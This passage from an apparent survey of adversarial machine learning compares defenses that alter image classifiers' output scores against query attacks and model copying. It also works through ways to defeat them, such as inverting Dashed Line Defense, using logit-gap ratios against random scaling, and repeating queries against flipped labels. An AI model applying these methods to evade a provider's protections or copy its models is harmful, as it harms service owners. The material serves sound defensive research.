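Fu and colleagues presented this defense at AISTATS 2026, a conference on statistics and machine learning. Like AAA, it divides the range of margins into intervals of length $t$. For a true margin $m$, let $b = t\lfloor m/t\rfloor$ be the start of its interval. The service then has two possible values to show:

$$\text{upper line: } b+ht+(1-h)(m-b), \qquad \text{lower line: } b+ht-h(m-b).$$

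Both lines start at $b+ht$. As the true margin increases through the interval, the upper line rises to $b+t$ and the lower line falls to $b$. The rule divides each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the two lines from one strip to the next. The tests use $t=6$, $h=0.3$ and 50 strips per interval, so each strip is 0.12 wide. For a margin $m$ between 0 and 6, the upper line is $1.8+0.7m$ and the lower line is $1.8-0.3m$.

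| True margin | Line | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | lower | 0.3 |
| 4.9 | upper | 5.2 |
| 4.7 | lower | 0.4 |
| 4.6 | upper | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | upper | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | lower | 1.5 |

An attacker searching for lower shown margins sees 0.3 when the true margin reaches 5.0. Every smaller true margin in the interval has a higher shown value, so the search rejects any further reduction unless a single change takes the true margin below zero. If the attacker switches to searching for higher shown margins, the step to 4.9 looks like a large improvement. But 4.9 is on the upper line, where a higher shown margin means a higher true margin, so the search then moves away from the boundary. These strips therefore mislead searches in both directions, while AAA misleads them in only one direction at a time.

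Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about a variant that chooses the upper line at random with probability $p$ for each query. They assume that the original image has a margin of at least $t$ and that no single step changes the margin by as much as $e$. An ordinary random search then succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (t-e)/e \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. With $p=0.5$ and $t=6$, the limit is 0.05% for $e=0.5$ and 3% for $e=1$. It is 50% for $e=3$, and for any larger $e$ it is 100%, which is no limit at all. Square Attack starts with very large steps, so the theorem probably doesn't cover the early part of the attack.

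By the other theorem, an attacker who reverses direction when stuck must do so at least $2\lfloor (t-2e)/e\rfloor\,p(1-p)$ times on average, which is five times for $e=0.5$. The attacker in the tests reverses after 23 failed proposals in a row, so five reversals use about 115 of the 2,500 queries in its budget. Because that is a small share, the case for the defense rests on the experiments.

### Four search tactics against Dashed Line Defense

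Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack under the same conditions as their AAA test, with 2,500 queries per ImageNet image. The table shows accuracy after the attack, without a defense and with Dashed Line Defense.

| Tactic | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.6% / 72.3% | 3.1% / 76.4% | 15.1% / 91.0% |
| Accept half of all worse images | 36.4% / 64.8% | 32.4% / 69.4% | 56.7% / 84.2% |
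| Accept worse images less and less often | 58.1% / 60.9% | 61.5% / 66.3% | 78.0% / 81.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% / 71.9% | 6.9% / 77.7% | 39.1% / 90.9% |

The defense did worst against the third tactic, simulated annealing, which left between 60.9% and 81.4% accuracy. Worst-case accuracy was 36.8% to 56.3% for AAA-sine and 53.1% to 73.0% for input noise of 0.02. Reversing direction badly weakened AAA but gained the attacker at most half a percentage point against this defense.

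The worst-case figures depend heavily on the strength of the annealing attack, which is weak. It left undefended networks only three to five points less accurate than defended ones. The attack's settings explain this. The attacker accepts an image whose shown margin is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 25 and shrinks by 0.3% each round. A change that raises the shown margin by 5 is accepted 82% of the time at the start and still 41% of the time after 500 rounds, so the attacker mostly ignores the scores for the first several hundred queries. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 and 1,500 queries, the defense's worst case was 70.6% to 81.5% accuracy, within about a point of what annealing left on undefended networks. These results show that annealing fails with or without the defense, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who searches greedily at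 first and escapes traps only when necessary.

Fu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 0.07 and varied the share of strips that use the upper line. The ordinary attack improved noticeably only when that share exceeded 90%, and reversing worked only when it was below 1.5%. A provider could therefore use the upper line, which stays closer to the true margin, for most strips. Longer intervals protected better but distorted the scores more.

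They chose fixed strips over random ones, although both gave nearly the same protection. If the line were chosen at random for each query, an attacker could repeat a query until it returned two different values. The larger value comes from the upper line, which falls steadily as the true margin falls, so the attacker could follow it to the boundary. They calculate that this would take an average of five queries per image when $p=0.5$, but the correct figure is three, because after the first answer each repeat has an even chance of returning the other value.

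### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues published Random Logit Scaling in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. For each query the service draws a new random number $c$, uniformly between two limits, and multiplies all logits by it:

$$z' = c\,z, \qquad c\sim U(a,b).$$

The main settings for the multiplier $c$ are the ranges 0.5 to 10 and 0.5 to 1,000. Because $c$ is positive, the order of the classes stays the same. The ratio of any two confidence scores changes from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^c$, so multipliers above 1 widen the relative gaps between scores and multipliers below 1 narrow them. The next table shows how four multipliers change the scores for the invented cat photograph from the first section.

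| Multiplier | Cat | Fox | Dog | Shown margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Every row uses the same picture. An attacker who sees the margin drop from 0.61 to 0.32 can't tell whether a change to the picture helped or the service drew a smaller multiplier. As with input noise, a lucky reading from a multiplier near 0.5 can also stall a random search.

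Dashtbani and colleagues prove that scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, and that a multiplier above 1 raises the top score while one below 1 lowers it. They prove nothing about how many queries an attack needs, and they acknowledge that enough repeated queries can remove the randomness.

With the wider range, the service comes close to returning only labels. About 99% of multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 exceed 10. If the top logit leads by 1, a multiplier of 10 gives the top class 99.995% of the probability it shares with the runner-up. The calibration measurements confirm this. The undefended ResNet-18 misclassifies 4.47% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so a service that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.0447. The measured error with the wider range was 0.0448.

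The next table shows success rates with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Images and network | Attack | No defense | Multipliers 0.5 to 10 | Multipliers 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| | SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
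| | Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| | SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

The defense protects less when the attacker may change the image more. With a budget of 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 images at the narrower setting and 85.5% at the wider one. BruSLeAttack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, succeeded on 94.1% and 79.4%, respectively, when it could alter 30 of the 1,024 pixels.

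The figures for a single setting also vary widely. For Square Attack on ResNet-18 with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, Dashtbani and colleagues report 40.5% and 51.3% after about 1,000 queries in two runs, and 56.4%, 59.9% and 69.3% after 10,000 queries in three others. The highest figure comes from the largest sample, all 10,000 test images. A ten-point difference between this defense and another could therefore fall within this spread.

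### Averaging over the random multiplier

Dashtbani and colleagues combined averaging with Square Attack on the same ResNet-18. For the first three columns, the attack had 1,000 rounds on 2,000 images, so repeating each query ten times took up to 10,000 queries. The other columns come from a separate test on 1,000 images.

| Defense | 1 repeat | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
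| Multipliers 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Multipliers 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Input noise 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |

Ten repeats raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% at the narrower setting and from 36.3% to 42.5% at the wider one. The paper concludes that a wider range forces the attacker to average over more queries, but the advantage disappears from 25 repeats on. The jump from 42.5% to 75.7% may partly reflect the change of test. Random Logit Scaling did better than input noise at every number of repeats, but an attacker willing to repeat queries still broke about three quarters of the images. With 100 repeats, a successful attack on the narrower setting took an average of about 2,200 queries, or 22 rounds, so the first few large squares must have produced most of the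 effect. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 2,200 queries cost about $5.

Averaging repeated queries is an inefficient way to undo the multiplier. The multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 10, with a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 2.74, so one reading of the gap between two logits is typically off by about half. To detect a 1% change in the gap, an attacker would have to send each of two images roughly 5,500 times. A later part of this section describes a much more efficient method that needs no repeated queries.

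### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues have the provider use the model's gradient, which the attacker lacks. The attacker estimates the direction in which the margin falls. For each query, the provider can calculate this direction exactly and then choose scores that would lead the attacker to estimate a different one.

1. Run the model and note the two leading classes.
2. Calculate the Jacobian $J$, a table of how fast each logit changes with each pixel value.
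3. From $J$ and the gradient $\nabla_z f$ of the margin with respect to the logits, calculate a target, $-J^{\mathsf T}J\,\nabla_z f$. It describes the logit weights that would turn the attacker's estimate as far as possible from the true direction.
4. Search for a new list of scores whose own gradient matches the target as closely as possible. The absolute changes to all scores may add up to at most 0.5.
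5. Rescale the list so that it adds up to 1. If another class has moved to the top, exchange the two scores to restore the label.

The method needs no retraining, and the same image always gets the same scores. But it needs the model's weights, so a company that resells access to someone else's model couldn't use it. The other two defenses need only the scores. Javeri and colleagues report that the method adds about 15% to the model's time per query. To limit the computing needed for the search in step 4 on ImageNet, they change only 20 of the 1,000 classes, those with the ten highest and ten lowest values in the target.

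Because the service has to keep the top class on top, it can tilt the attacker's direction but will rarely reverse it completely. With scores of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.08 for dog, slightly raising the cat's logit increases the margin, the cat's lead over the fox, at a rate of 0.42. Raising the fox's logit reduces the margin at a rate of 0.40, and raising the dog's reduces it at a rate of 0.03. New scores change the sizes of these rates, but their signs stay the same as long as the cat leads the fox.

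### The theory of gradient confusion and the measured angles

The more useful of the two theorems concerns random search. Let $f$ be the true margin, $\tilde f$ the margin that the service shows, and $\theta$ the angle between their gradients at the current image. For a random step of size $\mu$, the chance that the attacker wrongly keeps or discards a change is at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\pi}-\frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{L(f)}{\|\nabla f\|}+\frac{L(\tilde f)}{\|\nabla\tilde f\|}\right),$$

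where $d$ is the number of values in the image and $L$ measures how sharply each margin curves. This is a true lower bound on the attacker's mistakes, which the theory of input noise lacked. On a straight slope only $\theta/\pi$ remains. An angle of 90° makes the decisions coin tosses, and an angle of 180° makes every decision wrong. But the correction grows with $\mu d$, and $d$ is 150,528 for an ImageNet picture, so the bound is useful only for very small steps or almost straight margins. It also assumes that the shown margin has a smoothly changing gradient, whereas the shown margin may jump when the set of 20 altered classes changes.

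The theorem on gradient estimation can't rule out a successful attack, because it gives only an upper limit on how steep the margin stays along the attacker's path. Javeri and colleagues argue that the attacker can't succeed when the two gradients point in opposing directions, because the limit then becomes arbitrarily loose. Qin and colleagues' theorem for input noise also gives only an upper limit, so it can't rule out success either.

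Their measurements also show that the gradients don't oppose each other. On ten ImageNet images, the average angle per image ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. On ten CIFAR-10 images over 100 rounds of Square Attack, the average stayed at 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. All these averages are below 90°, so a step that lowers the shown margin still tends to lower the true one. By the $\theta/\pi$ formula, an angle of 28° causes 16% wrong decisions, about half the rate caused by input noise of the same size as the attacker's step.

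Some other effect probably accounts for much of the protection. AAA had angles near zero and still held Square Attack to a lower success rate than gradient confusion did on a vision transformer. One possible explanation is that the service solves a separate optimization for every image, so two nearly identical images may get noticeably different scores. The paper cautions that the angle measurements do not establish the cause.

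### Results within 1,000 queries

All the attacks had a budget of 1,000 queries per image. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Gradient Confusion Defense cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for AAA and 47.3% for Random Logit Scaling. It also had the lowest success rates for SignHunter (14.5%) and BruSLeAttack (38.6%), but Random Logit Scaling did slightly better against Bandit (25.1% versus 28.1%). On the transformer ViT-B/16 with ImageNet images, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion Defense against both Square Attack (26.7% versus 33.8%) and SignHunter (15.1% versus 21.4%).

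To test the defenses against attackers who know about them, Javeri and colleagues combined Square Attack with either averaging over ten repeats or reversing after ten failures. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and ViT-B/16, and they report the more successful combination for each defense.

| Defense | Averaging | Reversing | Worse for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
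| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The last row understates how often attacks succeed. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion Defense on the same network, more than either adapted version. Averaging repeated queries can't help against a defense that gives the same answer every time, and repeating each query ten times leaves only 100 rounds out of 1,000 queries. With 33.8% as the worst case, Gradient Confusion Defense's lead over Random Logit Scaling shrinks from six points to about two, which is roughly one standard error for samples of this size.

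The small query budget also weakens both adaptive attacks. In an earlier test, the reversing attack needed an average of 2,946 queries per success against AAA-sine. Averaging succeeded on more than 60% of images behind Random Logit Scaling only with 25 or more repeats, which leaves at most 40 rounds at this budget. Neither attack targets Gradient Confusion Defense, because averaging removes randomness and reversing was designed for AAA's waves. The table compares the defenses using these two borrowed attacks, and an attack built for Gradient Confusion Defense has yet to be tried.

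### The cost in accuracy, distorted scores and calibration

None of the three defenses changes a label, so clean accuracy stays the same, but the scores lose their meaning for users. Two groups have measured this loss. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all scores and can be at most 2. Half of this distance is the share of the total probability that the service moved between classes. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ distance and the calibration error on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

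| Defense | Average $\ell_1$ change, ImageNet | Largest $\ell_1$ change | Average $\ell_2$ change, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Input noise 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Noise on the logits | 0.26 | 1.77 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| AAA-sine | 0.28 | 1.60 | not given | 0.022 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.33 | 1.74 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
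| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | not given | not given | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 0.58 | 1.25 | not given | not given |

Gradient Confusion Defense moved an average of 29% of the probability, Random Logit Scaling about 17%, and input noise about 6%. Moving 29% amounts to a total score change of 0.58, which is above the limit of 0.5 that the provider sets for the search, presumably because the service rescales the scores and repairs labels afterwards. Gradient Confusion Defense changed the scores of all 1,000 images by at least 0.07, while the other defenses left some images almost unchanged.

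Random Logit Scaling distorted scores less than input noise did on CIFAR-10, but three times as much on ImageNet. The two measures of distortion differ, but the images probably matter more. The CIFAR-10 model gives most pictures almost 100% for one class, and a multiplier above 1 can hardly change that. ImageNet models spread their scores over more classes, so scaling can change them more. Providers of services with many classes should therefore expect the larger distortion.

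Dashtbani and colleagues write that their defense harms calibration less than input noise does. At its narrower setting, the defense did less harm than noise of 0.02, which had a calibration error of 0.045, but more harm than noise of 0.01. They recommend the defense mainly for services where the top label matters more than its score. A customer who sends the same photograph twice will also get two different scores.

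Fu and colleagues didn't measure distortion or calibration, but the rule is enough for a rough calculation. When only two classes have a real chance, true margins of 5.85 and 5.9 both mean a top score of 99.7%. The service returns 99.7% for the first but 51% for the second, which falls in a lower strip. Suppose a customer accepts every answer that scores above 90% and checks the others by hand. Among photographs with true margins below 6, those in lower strips never get more than 86%, so the customer checks all of them, however high their true scores are. In upper strips, the customer accepts the answer for every photograph with a true score above 64%. Which answers the customer accepts is therefore nearly random for photographs with margins below 6. Photographs with margins above 6 keep a score of at least 99.7%.

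### Information that the altered scores still carry

Scaling all logits by one number leaves the ratios between their differences unchanged. If the logits are $z_1$ for the top class, $z_2$ for the runner-up and $z_3$ for another class, then

$$\frac{c z_1-c z_2}{c z_1-c z_3}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}.$$

For example, a picture might have logits of 9 for cat, 4 for fox and 1 for dog, and a change to it might move them to 8.5, 4.5 and 1. The true margin between cat and fox drops from 5 to 4. If the service draws a multiplier of 0.6 for the original picture and 7 for the changed one, the shown margins are 3 and 28, so an ordinary search rejects the change. The ratio of the cat-fox gap to the cat-dog gap drops from 0.625 to 0.533 whatever the multipliers are, so an attacker who minimizes this ratio keeps the change. The ratio reaches zero exactly when cat and fox tie. It can also fall when only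 the dog's logit falls, but an attacker can reduce this problem by dividing by the average gap between cat and all other classes instead.

The attacker needs precise scores for this. Dashtbani and colleagues assume a service that returns the scaled logits, which makes it easy. If the service returned confidence scores, the attacker would have to take their logarithms first. With a multiplier of 10 and a gap of 5, the runner-up's score is about $2\times10^{-22}$, which a computer can store but which a service that rounds to a few decimals would return as zero. Rounding would therefore add protection here, but it would also make the service even more like one that returns only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues derive the formula for the ratio of two scaled scores in an appendix, to show that the defense preserves the ranking, but they didn't test an attacker who uses it. Neither did Javeri and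 colleagues, who attacked the defense with averaging and reversing.

Dashed Line Defense has a similar problem, because an attacker who knows $t$ and $h$ can undo the rule. The attacker can tell which line a shown margin comes from, although Fu and colleagues argue that attackers are misled because they can't. In the first interval, the lower line only produces values up to 1.8 and the upper line only values from 1.8 up. A shown margin of 0.3 must come from the lower line, so the true margin is $(1.8-0.3)/0.3 = 5.0$. A shown margin of 5.23 must come from the upper line, so the true margin is $(5.23-1.8)/0.7 = 4.9$. The same method works in every other interval, because the shown margin is always in the same interval as the true one. The attacker needs only one query and doesn't need to know where the strips lie.

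A provider could keep $t$ and $h$ secret, but an attacker could guess them and check the guess by gradually blending one picture into another. Only the correct values turn the jumping scores into a smooth curve. An attacker could also avoid the rule by sending several near-copies of each image. The strips are only 0.12 wide, so tiny changes often move an image from one strip to the next, and the highest of a few readings probably comes from the upper line. Fu and colleagues rejected random strips because of this same trick, but none of their four tactics uses it or the inversion.

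The defense also changes only the top class's score. If the service returns logits, the fox's logit is exact, and the attacker can try to raise it. If it returns confidence scores, the ratios between the fox's score and those of the other 998 losing classes, such as the dog, are exact, so the attacker can see whether the fox's score is rising relative to theirs. The cat's true logit stays hidden, but many changes that raise the fox's logit also lower the cat's. Fu and colleagues chose this version for its simplicity and didn't test whether the unchanged scores help an attacker.

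On ImageNet, Gradient Confusion Defense preserves the ratios among the scores of 980 classes because it multiplies them all by the same number. These ratios matter most to an attacker who wants the model to choose a particular wrong class that it ranks low, but Javeri and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. The two top-scoring classes are probably among the other 20, whose ratios change, so an untargeted attacker would learn less from the scores than with the other two defenses. On CIFAR-10, the ratios among all ten scores may change.

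### Label-only attacks and who has run the tests

Like AAA, all three defenses have no effect on label-only attacks. HopSkipJump, the label-only attack described earlier, brought about 70% of its CIFAR-10 examples within 8/255 of the original in 1,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images against Gradient Confusion Defense and on 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling, with the same number of queries and a larger perturbation budget of 0.05. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but an attacker facing one of these defenses would do well to try a label-only attack first.

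Nearly all the evidence for the three defenses comes from their designers. Only Random Logit Scaling has been tested in another paper, by Javeri and colleagues, which shares its senior author, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, with the original. The results in the two papers agree. In the later paper, Square Attack succeeded on 47.3% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries, compared with 51.3% in the original test, and on 59.8% of ImageNet images behind ResNet-50, compared with 59.6% in the original with ten times the queries. No one appears to have compared Dashed Line Defense with either of the other two, and no independent group seems to have published an attack on any of the three. The code for all three is public.

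## Altered answers against model copying and membership inference

The attacks described so far aim to find an input that the model gets wrong. Two other query attacks have different goals. In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers, which saves the cost of labeling data and produces a surrogate for planning other attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

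A few wrong answers can ruin a search for adversarial examples, which compares nearly identical images. Copying a model is less sensitive to errors. The attacker sends thousands of different images and needs only roughly right answers, because training averages over them and random errors mostly cancel. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, measured this on CIFAR-10 by shifting some of the probability in each answer to a random wrong class. When the shifts had lowered the provider's own accuracy by one point, the copy's error rate had risen only from 9.0% to 9.8%. Errors do more damage if they all push the copy's training in the same direction. Limiting queries that are near-copies of one image doesn't help, since the attacker can send ordinary photographs once each.

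### Rounding and exact copies of simple models

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested rounding against attacks that copy simple models exactly. A logistic regression, for example, turns $d$ input values into one score $p$ using $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and the score reveals a linear equation:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

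An attacker who sends $d+1$ suitable inputs gets $d+1$ equations and can solve for every weight. The researchers trained four small models on Amazon's prediction service and copied them this way for 3 to 15 cents each. The copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested.

Rounding adds a small error to each equation. For example, a true score of 0.7311 gives a right-hand side of 1.000, while the rounded score 0.73 gives 0.995. Scores above 0.995 round to 1.00 and give no usable equation, so the attacker has to choose inputs with middling scores. Sending more inputs than there are unknowns averages out the remaining errors. In the tests, rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but still much better than copies made from labels alone.

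Rounding worked better against attacks on decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions into end points called leaves. A leaf's score often identifies it, so an attacker can change one input value at a time and see when the input reaches a different leaf. If two leaves return the same label and score, the attacker may miss the question that separates them. One tree of 193 leaves had only 28 distinct answers even before rounding, and the basic attack's copy agreed with it on 92% of test inputs. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but two trees remained fully exposed until scores were rounded to two.

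### Copying as active learning

Tramèr and colleagues also copied linear classifiers from labels alone. One method trains a copy on a few random inputs, queries new inputs on which the copy is least certain, retrains and repeats. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the queries cost about 8 cents.

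Active learning tries to train models with as few labels as possible by using the model's own uncertainty to choose which examples to label. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, argued that active learning and model extraction are nearly the same problem, so improvements in active learning directly improve extraction. *ALDEN* (2026), which uses active learning to extract private data, credits them with one of the first theoretical analyses of how much active learning reduces the number of queries for linear classifiers and decision trees.

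An attacker can copy a model with fewer queries by choosing the inputs. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a secret threshold. An attacker who sends random scores needs about 200 of them before the closest approval and the closest refusal are 0.01 apart. A binary search needs seven. For a linear classifier with $d$ weights and a target error of $\epsilon$, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $d/\epsilon$ with random inputs and as $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ with chosen ones.

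This connection also gives a price for random labels, a defense that Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered. Suppose copying a yes-or-no classifier takes $q$ correct labels, and the service flips each answer independently with probability $e$. The attacker can send every query $r$ times and take the majority. The chance that a majority is wrong is at most $\exp(-r(1-2e)^2/2)$, so all $q$ majorities are right with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

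$$r \ge \frac{2\ln(q/\delta)}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

The number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of $q$. For the 827 queries above, with 10% of labels flipped and a 5% risk of any error, the formula gives 31 repeats. By an exact calculation, 15 are enough, for a total of 12,405 queries, which cost about $1.24 instead of 8 cents. The formula becomes infinite only when half of the answers are wrong, which would make them useless to customers too. If the service always gives the same wrong label for the same input, repeating queries doesn't help, but the attacker can label more inputs instead and let training average out the errors.

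The link to active learning also casts doubt on some reported thefts. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) notes that researchers have claimed to copy neural networks with about a thousand queries, and a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment with about two thousand. Active learning gets less impressive results in comparable settings. The paper attributes most of the apparent success to data the attackers already had. Tests of defenses have a similar problem, because many of the attackers in them start from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Some of the copy's accuracy therefore comes from pretraining, which no defense could undo.

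### Hiding the ranking of the losing classes

Scores help a copier most when they describe the losing classes. A cat photograph with 8% for fox and 2% for dog teaches the copy something about three classes, and the label "cat" teaches it about one. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, designed the reverse sigmoid to spoil this information. For a true score $p_k$, the service returns

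$$\tilde p_k=\alpha\left(p_k-\beta\left(s\bigl(\gamma\,s^{-1}(p_k)\bigr)-\tfrac12\right)\right),$$

where $s(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and $s^{-1}$ is its inverse. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ makes the scores add up to 1 again.

With $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0.2$ and true scores of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for fox and 0.02 for dog, the service returns 0.662, 0.167 and 0.172. Fox's true score is four times dog's, but its returned score is slightly lower. Two different true scores can also produce the same returned score, so the attacker can't simply invert the formula. With $K$ classes, each answer may have up to $2^K$ candidate sets of true scores.

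The next table shows how often a copy trained on 19,200 queries agreed with the original model. The last two columns give how often the defended service returned the original label and how far it moved each class's score on average, to show the effect on customers.

| Images | Copy agrees, no defense | Copy agrees, reverse sigmoid | Original label kept | Average change per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
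| MNIST | 93% | 68% | 99% | 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95% | 70% | 99% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 85% | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 2% | 100% | 0.02 |

Lee and colleagues note that the average change per class is below 0.2 on most datasets, but that is close to the largest change possible. The scores can change by at most 2 in total, or 0.2 per class when there are ten classes. On MNIST, the scores customers received had changed by 1.7 in total, so the class that had clearly scored highest looked like one of several candidates. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.48 exceeds the limit and must be an error.

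The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defense. On CIFAR-10, a copy with the same reverse sigmoid built into it agreed with the original on 10% of images, no better than guessing. An attacker who trained a small network on 16,670 pairs of true and altered scores recovered part of the lost information, but the copy still agreed on only 22%. When an attacker ignored the scores and trained on the labels alone, the copy agreed on 78%.

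### Answers that misdirect the copy's training

Prediction Poisoning goes after the training process itself. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, start from the way a network learns. For each image there is a direction in which the copy's weights would move if the answer were entirely "cat", another for "fox", and so on. Write these directions as the rows of a table $G$. The copy's actual update is their sum, weighted by the returned scores, or $G^{\mathsf T}p$. The provider looks for altered scores $\tilde p$ that turn the update as far as possible from its true direction:

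$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\left\|\frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde p}{\|G^{\mathsf T}\tilde p\|}-\frac{G^{\mathsf T}p}{\|G^{\mathsf T}p\|}\right\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|\tilde p-p\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

The provider can't see the copy, so it calculates $G$ on a stand-in network with random weights. It then tries each answer of the form "100% class $k$", picks the one that changes the direction of the copy's training update the most, and blends it with the true scores until the total change reaches $\epsilon$.

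Orekondy and colleagues tested a defense that alters the model's answers against an attacker who sends 50,000 photographs unrelated to the model's task. On MNIST, the copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the provider's own accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the provider's fell by two points. Neither querying each image several times nor adding random crops and flips helped the attacker.

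Accuracy does not capture most of the harm to customers. Settings that kept the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy within ten points of the original had $\epsilon$ between 0.95 and 0.99. If the model is certain that a picture shows a cat, a total change of 0.99 lets the service return 50.5% for cat and 49.5% for a wrong class. Cat is still the top answer, so accuracy drops little. Even with a total change of 1 and exact knowledge of the copy's weights, the defense turned the copy's updates by only 25° on average, so the copy still learned, but more slowly. The average update pointed away from the true direction only with $\epsilon=2$, which allows any answer.

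Mazeika and colleagues raise two further problems. Calculating $G$ takes a separate backward pass through the network for each class, which is too slow for services with thousands of classes. The changes to different answers may also point in opposite directions and cancel. Their defense, GRAD², fixes a target direction $z$ in advance and maximizes the push along it:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\;\langle G^{\mathsf T}\tilde p,\,z\rangle \quad\text{with}\quad \|\tilde p-p\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

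The defense sets every entry of $z$ to 1. This direction is arbitrary, but using it for every query makes all the altered answers push the copied model the same way.

1. Calculate a value for each class, $Gz$, which shows how strongly probability on that class pushes the copy along $z$. This costs about as much as three extra runs of the model, however many classes there are.
2. Move a probability of $\epsilon/2$ to the class with the highest value.
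3. Take it from the class with the lowest value, then from the next lowest if the first runs out.

Suppose the scores are 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.08 for dog, the values are −1, 0.2 and 1.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The service moves 0.1 from cat to dog and returns 0.52, 0.30 and 0.18. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other change of this size pushes the copy further.

The next table shows the copy's accuracy when the attacker has photographs similar to the provider's training images. In the two middle columns, each defense is as strong as possible while lowering the provider's accuracy by one point. In the last two columns, the limit is instead on the average total change to the scores.

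| Images | No defense | Prediction Poisoning, cost of 1 point | GRAD², cost of 1 point | GRAD², change of 0.1 | GRAD², change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.6% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 57.0% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| CUB200 | 59.7% | 50.4% | 45.9% | 58.2% | 44.4% |

Changes that customers would hardly notice gave almost no protection. A total change of 0.1, which moves 5% of the probability, raised the copied model's error by at most 1.5 percentage points. A useful effect required a total change of 0.5, which moves 25% of the probability. The reverse sigmoid was even weaker at this size, raising the copied model's error on CIFAR-10 only from 9.0% to 9.3%.

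The experiments also gave the provider an advantage that a real service would lack. GRAD² works best when the stand-in network trains on the attacker's own queries, and Mazeika and colleagues assume that all of those queries arrive before the provider answers any of them. A real service would have to update the stand-in continually on a mixture of customers' and attackers' images.

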